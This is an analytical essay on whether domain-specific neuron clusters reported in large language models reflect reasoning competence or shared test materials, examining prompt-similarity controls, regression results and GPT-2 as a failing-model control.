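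Clustering the overlaps is a stricter test than the permutation test, but it doesn't rule out an effect of templates either. Suppose the language and formal tasks formed two perfect clusters, and the physical and social tasks split into one cluster of the ten with solved examples and another of the eight without. The last two clusters would then separate formats instead of physical and social reasoning. The adjusted Rand index would still be 0.84, because the formal tasks contribute so many of the pairs. There is no reason to think the actual clusters looked like this, but the reported index of 0.78 is too low to rule it out.

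### Comparing the clusters with the prompts

Han and colleagues used four measures of how similar two tasks' prompts are:

- TF-IDF counts the words in each task's prompts and gives more weight to rarer ones. It ignores word order and treats "glad" and "happy" as unrelated.
- GloVe gives each word a fixed vector based on the words that tend to appear near it. Words with related meanings therefore have similar vectors.
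- SBERT is a separate transformer that turns a whole sentence into a vector. Its developers trained it so that sentences people consider similar have similar vectors.
- Input-token embeddings are the vectors that Qwen2.5-32B, one of the six models, looks up for each token before its first layer.

For the three measures based on vectors, they averaged the vectors within each prompt where necessary and then across all of a task's prompts. They computed the similarity of every pair of tasks, put these similarities through the same clustering procedure as the neuron overlaps, and compared the resulting four groups with the four domains. They also ran a regression for each measure, which gives the last column:

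| Measure of similarity | Adjusted Rand index | p-value of the index | Same-domain coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron overlap | 0.78 | < 0.001 | – |
| SBERT | 0.39 | < 0.001 | 0.14 |
| GloVe | 0.36 | < 0.001 | 0.47 |
| TF-IDF | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| Input-token embeddings | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.42 |

Clusters based on neuron overlap match the domains twice as well as clusters based on the best measure of wording. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that the method merely sorts prompts by vocabulary. The result for input-token embeddings also means that the domains were not already easy to separate in the average vectors that enter Qwen2.5-32B.

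But these four measures cover only part of what the tasks have in common. They use only the original prompts, so they contain no information about the edits, or about the correct answers except where an answer happens to appear in the prompt. They are also based mostly on wording that both versions of a prompt share, and minimal pairs already remove the direct effect of that wording. The edits and answers can affect neuron scores directly, but they remain untested.

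A measure of similarity between edits would fill part of this gap. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared the differences in activation between the two sentences of a minimal pair, using 150,000 pairs and more than 100 models. Researchers could do something similar with SBERT by subtracting the alternative prompt's vector from the original's. They would have to ignore the sign of each difference, since which version counts as the original is arbitrary. Subtracting the vectors for the two answers in the same way would measure similarity between answers. If either measure recovered the domains about as well as neuron overlap does, the case that the clusters reflect reasoning would be much weaker.

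### The regression and the lower SBERT coefficient

The regression tests whether two tasks from the same domain overlap more than we would expect from the similarity of their prompts. For all 1,035 pairs of tasks, Han and colleagues fitted

overlap = c + β × same domain + γ × prompt similarity

"Same domain" is 1 if the two tasks belong to one domain and 0 otherwise. Overlap and prompt similarity are both measured in standard deviations, so the coefficient β is the extra overlap between two tasks in the same domain, compared with two tasks from different domains whose prompts are equally similar. It was between 0.38 and 0.47 with three of the similarity measures and 0.14 with SBERT, and all four values were significant (p < 0.001).

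Han and colleagues don't report β without any measure of similarity, but we can estimate it. In each of the six models, average overlap was at least 0.68 standard deviations higher within domains than across them, using the spread within each group. This corresponds to a β of about 0.65 or more in the regression's units. The estimate is rough because the regression uses overlaps averaged across the models. If it is about right, accounting for SBERT similarity removes more than three-quarters of the domain effect, and about 2 percentage points of the original 9.9-point gap in overlap would remain.

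Most of the clustering may reflect what the prompts are about. Alternatively, controlling for SBERT similarity may remove part of a real effect, because questions that require reasoning about minds are nearly always about people, and any good measure of meaning will tend to give social tasks similar vectors. The regression can't distinguish these interpretations. GloVe recovers the domains almost as well as SBERT (0.36 against 0.39) but leaves a coefficient of 0.47, so recovering the domains doesn't seem to be enough to lower the coefficient. SBERT similarity probably also predicts which pairs overlap more within a domain, or which overlap across domains.

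The 0.14 that remains is not clear evidence of shared computation either. Suppose that overlap depended entirely on how similar the materials are, and that SBERT captured only a share r of the variance in that similarity, with errors unrelated to domain. The regression would attribute some of the missing similarity to the domain. If β₀ is the coefficient without SBERT and ρ is the correlation between overlap and "same domain", the remaining coefficient would be

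β = β₀ (1 − r) / (1 − ρ² r)

With β₀ = 0.65, ρ = 0.29 and r = 0.8, this gives 0.14. So if SBERT missed a fifth of the variance, the materials alone could produce the reported coefficient. Nobody has measured r, so 0.8 is an assumption. Still, a coefficient this small could be evidence of something else only if SBERT measured the materials very accurately, and SBERT contains no direct information about edits and little about answers.

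### Tasks that would separate the explanations

In the current tasks, domain and materials mostly vary together. A crossed design varies them separately by presenting each kind of reasoning in the same set of formats.

The arithmetic tasks already separate calculation from format in part. Han and colleagues use four kinds of calculation in both symbols and words, such as "132 − 129 =" and "one hundred and sixteen plus six hundred and ninety-five equals". If the lists reflect the calculation, symbolic addition and subtraction should overlap more with the verbal version than with symbolic multiplication and division. If they reflect the format, the reverse should be true. The two propositional logic tasks allow a similar comparison, because both change "right" to "wrong", one in ordinary sentences and the other in symbols. The two syllogism tasks are less suitable because they differ in both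 edits and format.

These comparisons would reveal how much format matters within formal reasoning. They wouldn't test whether formal reasoning is separate from social or physical reasoning. For that, researchers could give a model the same scenario and ask questions from different domains. For example, Wei asks Ali to put a particular object in a bucket of water, and Ali puts in either a cork or a stone:

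| Wei asks for | Ali puts in | Does it float? | Is Wei pleased? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a cork | a cork | yes | yes |
| a cork | a stone | no | no |
| a stone | a cork | yes | no |
| a stone | a stone | no | yes |

The edit always changes the object that Ali puts in, which changes the answer to both questions. The scenarios, template and answer words are identical for the physical and social questions. Because Wei sometimes wants the stone, the two questions have different answers half the time. A model could answer the social question just by checking whether the two objects match, so a proper test would need many more kinds of scenario. If the lists from such a test still grouped by domain, the scenarios, edits and answers couldn't explain the grouping. If the groups disappeared, the original clusters were probably due in large part to the materials.

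Neurons that promote "yes" or "no" would appear on the lists for both questions and raise the overlap across domains. This is harmless as long as researchers compare physical tasks in the same format, because all of those lists would contain these neurons. Answer letters would have the same effect. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2026) scores neurons on questions with shuffled answer options, so that an option's position doesn't indicate its content. If all 46 tasks used options A and B in random order, a neuron that promotes "A" could help in every domain, while a neuron that promotes "floats" would have no direct effect on the answer.

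*Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (2024) could supply some of the materials. It provides test items in eleven areas, both social and physical, in which one small change, such as "left" to "right", reverses which statement is plausible. Han and colleagues adapted three of their social tasks from it but none of their physical ones. Physical tasks from the same source, with the same "Do you think that … or …?" question, would let researchers compare the two domains without changing the template.

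## What can be learned from a model that fails the tasks?

A crossed design separates the effects of the materials from those of competence by changing the tasks, while a failing-model control does so by changing the model. Researchers run the same analysis, with the same tasks, on a model that can read the test materials but can't solve the tasks. This model should also have the clusters if the materials alone produce them, but not if the clusters depend on competence.

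Han and colleagues chose GPT-2 on this reasoning. They had to drop their 60% threshold because it would have left GPT-2 with only a few simple language tasks. Li and colleagues instead avoided tasks that their models couldn't do, arguing that searching for a task's neurons is meaningless if the model has no mechanism for the task. In a control, the lack of a mechanism is an advantage. The analysis still returns a list for every task, because it takes the highest-scoring neurons however low their scores are. If those lists cluster by domain in a model that can't do the tasks, something other than competence must be producing the clusters.

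### Three possible outcomes

| Where the failing model has clusters | What this supports | What could still be true instead |
|---|---|---|
| In all four domains | The materials are enough to produce clusters | The model can do the tasks but fails to show it |
| In none | Clusters depend on competence | The model is too weak to represent the materials, or the analysis doesn't work on it |
| Only in domains where it succeeds | Clusters depend on competence | Those domains have the simplest materials, or their tasks share answer words |

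Finding clusters for all four domains in the failing model would weaken the competence explanation, but it wouldn't prove that the clusters in large models come only from the materials. Suppose the within/cross ratio were 2 in the failing model and 4 in the large ones. The materials would then explain some of the modularity, and competence might explain the rest. Researchers therefore need to compare the size of the effect between the two kinds of model, as well as test whether it is significant in each.

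If the failing model has no clusters, we can't tell whether that is because it lacks competence or because the analysis can't find clusters in a model like this. Finding clusters in one domain where the model succeeds would remove part of that doubt by showing that the analysis can detect them there. But a weak model may succeed in a domain because the domain's materials are simple, for example when the answer depends on one nearby word. The model might represent those materials well and the others badly, and then the materials explanation would also predict clusters only in that domain.

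Shared answer words are harder to control for. Neurons that promote plural nouns can link the language tasks only in a model that is good at choosing between singular and plural, so these clusters would disappear in a model that fails the tasks, as the competence explanation predicts. Testing a failing model therefore can't rule out that the tasks share only their last step, however well researchers choose the model.

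### How closely the models have to match

We can measure the strength of this evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. All the probabilities here are illustrative. Suppose a failing model would have no clusters with probability 0.9 if clusters depend on competence, and with probability 0.1 if the materials produce them. If researchers then find no clusters, the likelihood ratio is

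0.9 / 0.1 = 9

Someone who had thought the two explanations equally likely should now be 90% confident in competence.

Now suppose the failing model is much smaller than the models it is compared with, and that the analysis would miss any clusters 60% of the time for unrelated reasons. For instance, the small model's training may have been too limited for it to represent the materials. The probabilities of finding no clusters become

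competence: 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96

materials: 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64

The ratio falls to 0.96 / 0.64 = 1.5, so the same person should be only 60% confident. Even a 20% chance of missing the clusters would lower the ratio from 9 to 3.3.

A poor match doesn't weaken the evidence from finding clusters in the same way. The probability of finding them in the small model is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 under the materials explanation and 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 under the competence explanation, so the ratio is still 9, in favour of the materials explanation. A poorly matched model can therefore provide strong evidence against the competence explanation but only weak evidence for it.

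The ideal control would match the large models in size, design and training and differ only in competence. This is hard to arrange because larger models with more training tend to be more competent. Testing several small models adds less evidence than the same number of independent results would, because small models probably miss clusters for the same reasons. Three independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would give a combined ratio of 3.4, but results from three small models would probably give less.

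A single control also says little about how much failing models vary. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes running an analysis on B null networks and computing

p = (1 + number of null networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

With one null network, p can't be lower than 1/2, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19. These figures assume that researchers draw the null networks at random from a defined family. A model chosen for being old and small doesn't meet that assumption, but having only one is still a problem. The small p-values from shuffling domain labels within a model don't solve it, because they describe only that model.

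### Which kind of failure the control needs

A model can fail for several reasons, and most of them make it a bad control. Take the question about how Ali feels after winning or losing a competition:

| Why the model fails | Example | Suitable as a control? |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't represent the content | It has no features that distinguish winning from losing | No, because neither explanation predicts clusters |
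| It represents the content but ignores the contrast when it answers | It distinguishes winning from losing, but this doesn't guide its choice of answer | Yes |
| It computes the answer but can't express it in the format | It could continue a story about Ali correctly, but the question format throws it off | No, because it has the underlying ability |
| It has a strong preference for one answer | "Won" makes "joyful" more likely, but "joyful" beats "sad" even after "lost" | No, because it responds to the right feature |

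The control needs a model that represents the content but ignores the contrast. The information about winning and losing must also reach the last token, because Han and colleagues score neurons only there. Researchers could check this by training a simple classifier on that token's activations to tell originals from alternatives. Passing would not be evidence of competence, since a random network might pass too, but the check only needs to show that the information is present.

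A model that fails the tasks can still produce informative lists of neurons. Some neurons may push towards the right answer while others push equally hard towards the wrong one, so the answer stays the same. The analysis keeps only neurons with positive scores, so those pushing towards the right answer would fill the lists. If these neurons respond to features the test materials share, such as whether an event is good or bad, the lists could cluster even though the model can't do the tasks.

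A model that strongly prefers one answer can give almost the same answers as a model that can't tell the inputs apart. Suppose the logit difference, "joyful" minus "sad", is +3 after "won" and +1 after "lost". The model gets the second question wrong, so the pair counts as a failure. But changing "won" to "lost" correctly lowers the logit difference by 2. Without a constant preference of 2 for "joyful", the values would be +1 and −1, and both answers would be right. Adding a constant to the logit difference doesn't change a neuron's activations or its gradient, so every neuron would get the same score with or without it. Clusters in this model would therefore not be evidence that the materials produce them.

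A model that responds to the contrast between two inputs but always prefers the same answer would have a both-correct rate near zero, and so would a model that ignores the contrast. This matters for GPT-2, which scores far below the 25% expected from guessing on the reasoning tasks because it tends to prefer the same answer for both inputs. A better measure would be the share of pairs in which the logit difference is higher on the original input than on the alternative. This share would be near 50% for a model that ignores the contrast and near 100% for one that responds to it, even if it always prefers the same answer.

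### Ability that the format hides

A small model is especially likely to have abilities that a test doesn't reveal. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared more and less demanding tests of analogical reasoning, reflective reasoning, word prediction and grammaticality judgment. Models did worse on the more demanding versions, and the gap was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training data. Giving two models the same prompt therefore doesn't guarantee an equally fair test. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) makes a similar point about comparisons between people and models, and adds that a demand trivial for people may not be trivial for a model.

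Han and colleagues, for instance, added two solved examples to seven of the physical reasoning tasks because accuracy was too low without them. In the original format, the large models would have looked much less competent at physical reasoning, even with the same weights.

Han and colleagues compare the probabilities of two given answers, which avoids the common requirement that a model produce an answer in the right form. The model still has to follow the instructions and understand the question. If it has the ability but the format hides it, clusters would look like an effect of the materials when they might reflect that ability. An absence of clusters would also be ambiguous, since neurons that compute the answer get no score if their output never affects the comparison.

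Hidden ability isn't always a problem. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* notes that models can do far better when they write out their reasoning than when they must answer directly. A model that can multiply three numbers only by writing out the steps does not compute the product just before a direct answer, so it counts as a failing model for this analysis.

### Right answers that are lucky

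The large models can also be less competent than their answers suggest. Suppose a model truly solves a share k of the pairs and guesses independently on both versions of the rest. Its both-correct rate is then

k + (1 − k) / 4

At the 60% threshold, k is about 0.47, and lucky pairs make up 22% of the pairs kept in the analysis. At 83%, which is close to the average for the six large models, they make up about 7%. The large model effectively fails on the lucky pairs, so its neuron scores there may reflect only the materials.

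Li and colleagues designed their method, NeuronLLM, partly to deal with lucky answers. They write three versions of each multiple-choice question, with the four options in different orders, and add up each neuron's scores over the three. A neuron that helps only when the right answer is option A should get a lower total than one that helps in every order. When they measure performance, they count a question as understood only if the model gets at least two of the three versions right. Random guessing would achieve this 16% of the time, compared with 25% if each question were asked only once. Requiring all three would reduce the rate to 1.6%.

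They don't test the shuffling separately from the rest of their method, so we don't know how much it improves the lists. Shuffling removes answers that are right because of luck or a preference for a position, but it can't detect every answer that is right for the wrong reason. A model that picks "joyful" because the word often appears near "won" will pick it wherever it appears among the options.

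### Three claims that need different evidence

If researchers find no clusters in a model that fails the tasks, they can at least conclude that the method doesn't create clusters from whatever it receives. One such model is enough to show this, whatever the reason it fails, even if it can't represent the content. The result leaves open whether the materials create clusters in models that read well enough.

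Han and colleagues think the comparison with GPT-2 suggests that the modularity isn't an artefact of the datasets and depends on a model's ability to solve the tasks. To show that clusters require competence, they would need a range of failing models that represent the materials and resemble the large models in other respects, but have no clusters. One well-chosen failing model with clusters would refute that claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends stating which alternatives a null baseline rules out and which it doesn't, and warns against measuring one quantity and making a claim about another. Han and colleagues make a claim about competence alone, but the models they compare also differ in many other ways.

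A stronger claim is that the clusters produce competence, meaning that models solve the tasks because they use separate neurons for different domains. Han and colleagues suggest this might be true because separate neurons could prevent different computations from interfering with one another, both when a model processes a text and when it learns. They leave the relationship between modularity and performance to future work. Ablation can't settle the question, because a model that used the same neurons for arithmetic and social reasoning would also get worse without them. A more direct test would be to train two otherwise similar models, discourage one from developing separate groups of neurons, and compare their accuracy. A failing model without clusters is equally consistent with modularity producing competence, competence producing modularity, or more training producing both.

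## What did GPT-2 show, and was it a fair control?

GPT-2 had a weaker version of the clusters, and much of this clustering depended on the language tasks, the only ones it could do. That fits the view that clusters depend on competence. But GPT-2 also differs from the six large models in size, training and how strongly it reacts to the test questions, so it wasn't a fair control for competence alone.

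OpenAI released GPT-2 in several sizes. Han and colleagues used the smallest, which has 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), roughly 200 to 1,000 times fewer than the large models have. They ran it on all 46 tasks without their accuracy threshold. These are its both-correct rates, the share of minimal pairs on which it preferred the right answer for both inputs:

| Domain | GPT-2 | Average of the six large models |
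|---|---|---|
| Language | 77% | 83% |
| Formal reasoning | 3% | 85% |
| Physical reasoning | 5% | 81% |
| Social reasoning | 9% | 77% |

(Elsewhere in the supplement, the large models' averages are 84% for language and 83% for social reasoning.)

### Why GPT-2 scores below chance

On the reasoning tasks, GPT-2 scores much lower than the 25% expected from independent guessing. Han and colleagues inspected its responses and found that it usually picks the same answer for both inputs, rather than systematically picking wrong answers. It then gets exactly one of the two right, and the pair counts as a failure.

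Let f be the share of pairs on which the model's preference changes between the two inputs, and g the share on which it changes in the right direction. The both-correct rate is g, and the accuracy on single inputs is

g + (1 − f) / 2

For independent guessing, f is 50% and g is 25%, so accuracy on single inputs is 50%. If GPT-2's preference changes in the wrong direction as often as in the right one, its 3% on formal reasoning means that its preference changes on only 6% of pairs, and its accuracy on single inputs is 3% + 47% = 50%. Under the same assumption, f is 10% for physical reasoning and 18% for social reasoning. GPT-2 may therefore be at chance on single questions even though its both-correct rate is far below chance, which might be why the supplement describes its performance as both at chance and below chance. The supplement also describes the reasoning scores as six to ten times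 below chance, but 3%, 5% and 9% are about eight, five and three times below 25%.

Han and colleagues infer that GPT-2 largely fails to recognise the contrast between the two inputs. But GPT-2 might respond to the contrast and still fail because it is biased too strongly towards one answer, and they don't report how far its logit difference moves between the two inputs. A consistent shift would mean that GPT-2 has part of the competence it is supposed to lack, while little or no shift would mean that its lists of neurons may be mostly noise.

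### How weak were the clusters?

Across all 46 tasks, GPT-2's within/cross ratio was 2.67, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 in the large models. GPT-2's overlap was significantly higher within domains than across them (p = 0.0003). Han and colleagues also report Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. It was 0.37 in GPT-2 and at least 0.68 in every large model.

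They then left out one domain at a time. Without language, the ratio fell to 1.57 and d to 0.17, with p = 0.05. Leaving out any other domain didn't weaken the effect. They take this to mean that GPT-2 has a cluster only in the one domain where it performs above chance, so modularity is "contingent on the model being able to actually perform the tasks".

The paper isn't consistent about the size of the effect. According to the main text, the modular architecture "did not emerge" in GPT-2, whereas the supplement reports a small but detectable effect. The supplement is accurate, since the effect is clearly significant with all 46 tasks.

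In the supplement, Han and colleagues also call GPT-2's effect an order of magnitude weaker than in any large model, but the reported values of d don't support this. The lowest d among the large models is 0.68, which is 1.8 times GPT-2's 0.37. GPT-2's d falls to 0.17 when language is left out, but that is still only four times smaller than 0.68, which includes language. The gap in percentage points could be ten times smaller in GPT-2, but they don't give its overlaps as percentages.

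### The same test on the large models

The fall from 2.67 to 1.57 is hard to interpret without knowing what happens to the large models when language is left out. Han and colleagues don't report this, but we can work it out from their averages for each domain. A domain with k tasks has k(k − 1)/2 pairs within it and k(46 − k) pairs with tasks from other domains. Multiplying the number of pairs by the average overlap gives a total for each domain:

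| Domain | Pairs within | Average overlap | Total | Pairs with other domains | Average overlap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 28 | 9.9% | 277 | 304 | 1.0% | 304 |
| Formal reasoning | 190 | 14.2% | 2,698 | 520 | 3.1% | 1,612 |
| Physical reasoning | 36 | 12.7% | 457 | 333 | 4.7% | 1,565 |
| Social reasoning | 36 | 8.6% | 310 | 333 | 3.0% | 999 |

The totals within domains add up to 3,742 over 290 pairs, or 12.9%. The totals across domains add up to 4,480, but this counts every pair twice, once for each of its two domains. The true total is 2,240 over 745 pairs, or 3.0%. Both averages match the published ones. Without language, they become

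within domains: (3,742 − 277) / (290 − 28) = 13.2%

across domains: (2,240 − 304) / (745 − 304) = 4.4%

and the ratio is 13.2 / 4.4 = 3.0. The same calculation for the other domains gives the last column here:

| Tasks included | GPT-2: d | GPT-2: p | GPT-2: ratio | Large models: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 46 | 0.37 | 0.0003 | 2.67 | 4.3 |
| Without language | 0.17 | 0.05 | 1.57 | 3.0 |
| Without formal reasoning | 0.47 | 0.002 | 4.10 | 3.7 |
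| Without physical reasoning | 0.38 | 0.0002 | 2.70 | 7.9 |
| Without social reasoning | 0.44 | 0.0001 | 4.36 | 4.5 |

The published averages are rounded, so the 7.9 ratio could be off by about 0.5 and the other ratios by up to 0.25.

Leaving out language lowers the ratio in the large models too, because language tasks overlap little with other tasks. Without them, the average overlap across domains rises from 3.0% to 4.4%. We should therefore expect the ratio to fall even in a model with four clear clusters. GPT-2's ratio fell by 41%, to 1.57, while the large models' ratio fell by 30%, to 3.0. So part of GPT-2's fall isn't evidence that it lacks reasoning clusters, but its reasoning tasks do seem to cluster less than those in the large models.

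The values of d support Han and colleagues more clearly. Without language, the gap between the large models' two averages shrinks only from 9.9 to 8.8 percentage points. If the standard deviation stayed the same, a d of 0.68 would fall to about 0.61, whereas GPT-2's fell by more than half.

The result without formal reasoning is less favourable to them. GPT-2's ratio rises to 4.10, slightly above the large models' 3.7, even though 18 of the 26 remaining tasks are physical and social tasks that GPT-2 mostly fails. The eight language tasks could be responsible. If the physical and social tasks overlapped no more within their domains than tasks do across domains, the language tasks would have to overlap about 12 times as much:

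(28 × 12.1 + 72 × 1) / 100 = 4.10

That is high but possible, since language tasks in the large models overlap ten times as much with one another as with other tasks.

### Was language GPT-2's only cluster?

Leaving out a domain tests whether the overall effect depends on it, not whether the domain has a cluster. Without physical reasoning, the large models' ratio rises from 4.3 to 7.9, yet the physical tasks in those models still form a cluster, overlapping 2.7 times as much with one another as with other tasks (p = 0.005). GPT-2 could also have a physical cluster, even though its ratio barely changes without the physical tasks.

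The result without language also depends mostly on formal reasoning, which supplies 190 of the remaining 262 pairs within domains. Suppose two formal tasks in GPT-2 overlap no more than two tasks from different reasoning domains do on average. To produce a ratio of 1.57, the physical and social tasks would then have to overlap within their domains about 3.1 times as much as that average:

(190 × 1 + 72 × 3.07) / 262 = 1.57

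The corresponding figure in the large models is 2.4. So GPT-2 could have a low ratio even if its physical and social clusters are at least as distinct, relative to that average, as those in models that solve the tasks.

All five of GPT-2's ratios are compatible with this. For example, physical tasks could overlap with each other 4.5 times as much as tasks from two different reasoning domains do on average, social tasks 1.6 times as much, and formal tasks no more than that average. A strong physical cluster would be awkward for Han and colleagues, because GPT-2 gets only 5% of physical pairs right and seven of the nine physical tasks share a template. But the ratios also fit other arrangements, including some with no strong physical cluster. GPT-2's average overlaps for each domain would show which arrangement is correct, but the supplement gives those averages only for the large models.

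The ratios do establish one difference in how GPT-2 handles the social tasks. Let W be the total overlap within domains, C the total across domains, and x the share of C that comes from pairs with a social task. The ratio for all 46 tasks gives

W = 2.67 × (290 / 745) × C = 1.04 C

Leaving out the social tasks leaves 254 pairs within domains and 412 across them, so the total within domains becomes

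4.36 × (254 / 412) × (1 − x) C = 2.69 (1 − x) C

This can't be larger than W, so x must be at least 61%. Social tasks appear in 45% of the cross-domain pairs, and in the large models those pairs account for 45% of the overlap. In GPT-2, therefore, cross-domain pairs that include a social task overlap at least about twice as much as those that don't. This supports the claim that GPT-2 lacks a separate set of neurons for social reasoning, although its social tasks could still overlap more with one another than with other tasks.

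### Could GPT-2's lists be mostly noise?

Attribution patching divides a change in the logit difference among neurons. Within one layer, the scores add up to roughly the effect of replacing all of that layer's neurons at the last token:

(o_1 − a_1) m′_1 + … + (o_n − a_n) m′_n ≈ m(o_1, …, o_n) − m(a_1, …, a_n)

Here o_i and a_i are neuron i's activations on the original and alternative inputs, and m′_i is its gradient. Suppose a large model's logit difference falls by 10, from +5 on the original input to −5 on the alternative, while GPT-2's falls by only 0.1, from +2.1 to +2.0. There is then little change to explain in GPT-2, and the neurons at the top of its lists may have high scores only by chance.

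Whether a weak effect can be detected depends on how consistent it is and how many pairs a task has. Suppose a neuron's score averages μ per pair and varies around that average with standard deviation σ. Its total over N pairs is then about Nμ, with a random error of about σ√N. If σ is the same for every neuron and the errors follow a normal distribution, chance alone gives one neuron in a thousand a total above 3.1σ√N. To stand out from these, a neuron with a real effect needs

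μ > 3.1σ / √N

μ has to be at least a tenth of σ for a task with 1,000 pairs, and more than a fifth of σ for the smallest task, which has 204 pairs.

The best reply to the objection is that the lists can contain real information even if GPT-2 reacts only weakly to each pair. This reply works only if the weak reactions are consistent, and nobody has checked that for the tasks GPT-2 fails.

If the lists were mostly noise, they might hardly overlap anywhere, as if the neurons had been picked at random, or the neurons whose scores vary most from pair to pair might appear on lists in every domain. Either way, the ratio would be close to 1, whether clusters in large models come from competence or from the materials. The weak clustering of GPT-2's reasoning tasks would then not be evidence for either explanation.

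Researchers could check for this by splitting each task's pairs into two random halves and making a list from each half. If the two lists for the same task hardly overlap, low overlap between different tasks means little. If the two lists overlap strongly, noise doesn't explain why GPT-2's reasoning tasks cluster weakly.

### Very short lists

GPT-2's lists are probably very short. Han and colleagues don't state their length, but they describe using the same procedure as for the large models, whose lists contain 1,311 to 2,523 neurons. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) counts 3,072 neurons in the last of GPT-2's 12 layers, and the other layers are the same size, so the top 0.1% of the model's 36,864 neurons is about 37.

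With 37 neurons on each list, one more shared neuron raises the overlap by about 1.4 percentage points, nearly half the large models' average overlap across domains. In the smallest of the large models, one more shared neuron raises it by 0.04 points.

This makes each overlap in GPT-2 imprecise, but it probably doesn't explain the low d. If GPT-2's lists shared neurons at the same rates as the large models' lists, chance variation in the number of shared neurons would add a spread of about 3 percentage points. The overlaps in the large model with the lowest d already have a standard deviation of at least 11.6 points, since the smallest gap in any large model is 7.9 points and 7.9 / 0.68 = 11.6. Combining the two gives

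√(11.6² + 3²) ≈ 12.0

which would lower d only from 0.68 to about 0.66. The two averages also cover hundreds of pairs, so much of the imprecision cancels out. And because the cutoff is a percentage, random lists would overlap by about 0.05% in GPT-2, as they would in the large models.

General-purpose neurons could lower the ratio of within-domain to cross-domain overlap more when lists are short. Balogh describes 27 neurons in GPT-2's last layer that work as a routing program, including five that shift its predictions towards function words, such as "the" and "of". If five neurons like these were on all 46 lists, and the other 32 places on each list were shared at the large models' rates, overlap would be about 20% within domains and 10% across them. The ratio would then be 1.9 instead of 4.3. On lists of 1,311 neurons, the same five would lower it only to about 4.1.

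This example is deliberately extreme. A neuron would appear on every list only if it responded to the edits in all 46 tasks and favoured the right answer on balance in each, and GPT-2 may not have five such neurons. Researchers could check by removing the neurons that appear on most of the lists and recomputing the overlaps.

### Size, training and the choice of pairs

| | GPT-2 | Six large models |
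|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 24 to 123 billion |
| Layers | 12 | 40 to 88 |
| Neurons | 36,864 | 1.3 to 2.5 million |
| Neurons on each list | about 37 | 1,311 to 2,523 |
| Training to follow instructions | no | yes |
| Pairs used for the lists | probably all | only pairs with both answers right |

A difference between the models is a problem for the control only if it could weaken the clusters in some way other than by making GPT-2 fail. For instance, a model with 12 layers can carry out fewer sequential steps than a model with 40. If GPT-2 fails at long sums for that reason and therefore has no formal cluster, the competence explanation is still right.

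In the large models, reasoning neurons are mostly in the middle and late layers, after the model has processed the text a great deal. GPT-2 may also have too few layers to represent a question in the same detail, so the materials might not produce clusters in GPT-2 even if they do in larger models.

Size creates a similar problem, because a small network may have to use the same neurons for more purposes, which would raise overlap across domains regardless of competence. Size doesn't seem to matter among the six large models. The smallest has a ratio of 3.5, the largest has 4.3, and one of the two models with 32 billion parameters has the highest, 5.9. But these models cover only a fivefold range in size, and it would be risky to assume that the same holds for GPT-2, which is 200 times smaller than the smallest of them.

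GPT-2 was also trained on a much smaller collection of web pages, which probably contained little code. Five of the twenty formal reasoning tasks use short Python programs. If GPT-2 barely represents what a Python loop is, neither explanation predicts that these tasks would cluster.

OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to continue text, without instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions. This could make GPT-2 look less competent than it is, because some of the prompts contain instructions such as "Reply with only the chosen statement, no other words." However, it can't explain most of GPT-2's failures. The nine arithmetic tasks rely least on instructions, and GPT-2's average on them can't be above 7%, because its average over all twenty formal tasks is 3%. Han and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which instruction tuning left a model's circuits largely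 unchanged, so the tuning seems unlikely to have created the large models' clusters.

Han and colleagues don't say whether they built GPT-2's lists only from pairs it answered correctly, as they did for the large models. If so, a typical formal task would have had about 30 usable pairs out of 1,000. GPT-2 would have succeeded on all of them, so the control would not have tested a failing model.

Han and colleagues probably included the pairs that GPT-2 got wrong, because they report results for all 46 tasks, and some tasks would otherwise have had few pairs or none. If so, the two analyses used different kinds of pairs. This is unlikely to matter much for the large models, which get more than 80% of pairs right on average. Running those models on every pair would confirm this.

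### Comparing domains within GPT-2

Comparing the language and reasoning tasks within GPT-2 weakens many of these objections. The language tasks went through the same 12 layers, with the same training and the same short lists, but contributed much more to the clustering than the reasoning tasks did. The analysis can therefore find clusters in a model this small. The large models also have clusters for the same reasoning tasks, so the tasks themselves don't prevent clustering. An alternative to the competence explanation has to involve both GPT-2 and the reasoning tasks.

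The noise objection meets this requirement. GPT-2 gets 77% of language pairs right, so its logit difference must change substantially between "The actresses" and "The actress", and we can look for the neurons that cause that change. We can't assume there is a substantial change on pairs where GPT-2 prefers the same answer for both prompts.

Another possible explanation is that GPT-2 represents the materials for some tasks better than others. Every language task is an ordinary sentence to complete, which is close to GPT-2's training task. The reasoning tasks include logical notation, code and lists of solved examples, which GPT-2 may represent poorly. Clusters produced by the materials could therefore also appear mainly in the language tasks.

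The language tasks may also be unusually easy to cluster, because five of the eight test grammatical agreement. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2026) found that language models use shared units for different kinds of agreement. GPT-2's language cluster may therefore be mostly an agreement cluster. That would still be a sign of competence, but of a much narrower kind than competence in language.

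Other models show a similar difference between language and reasoning. *The LLM Language Network* (2024) located language units in models with the method that neuroscientists use to find the language network in people. Ablating 1% of a model's units, chosen this way, severely damaged its language in every model tested. But only three models had specialised units for the kind of reasoning associated with the multiple demand network, and only four had them for social reasoning. The comparison with GPT-2 is indirect because this method selects units differently from attribution patching. Still, the results suggest that language clusters are easier to find than reasoning clusters in many models, and that finding a language cluster in GPT-2 is only a limited test of whether the analysis would have detected other clusters.

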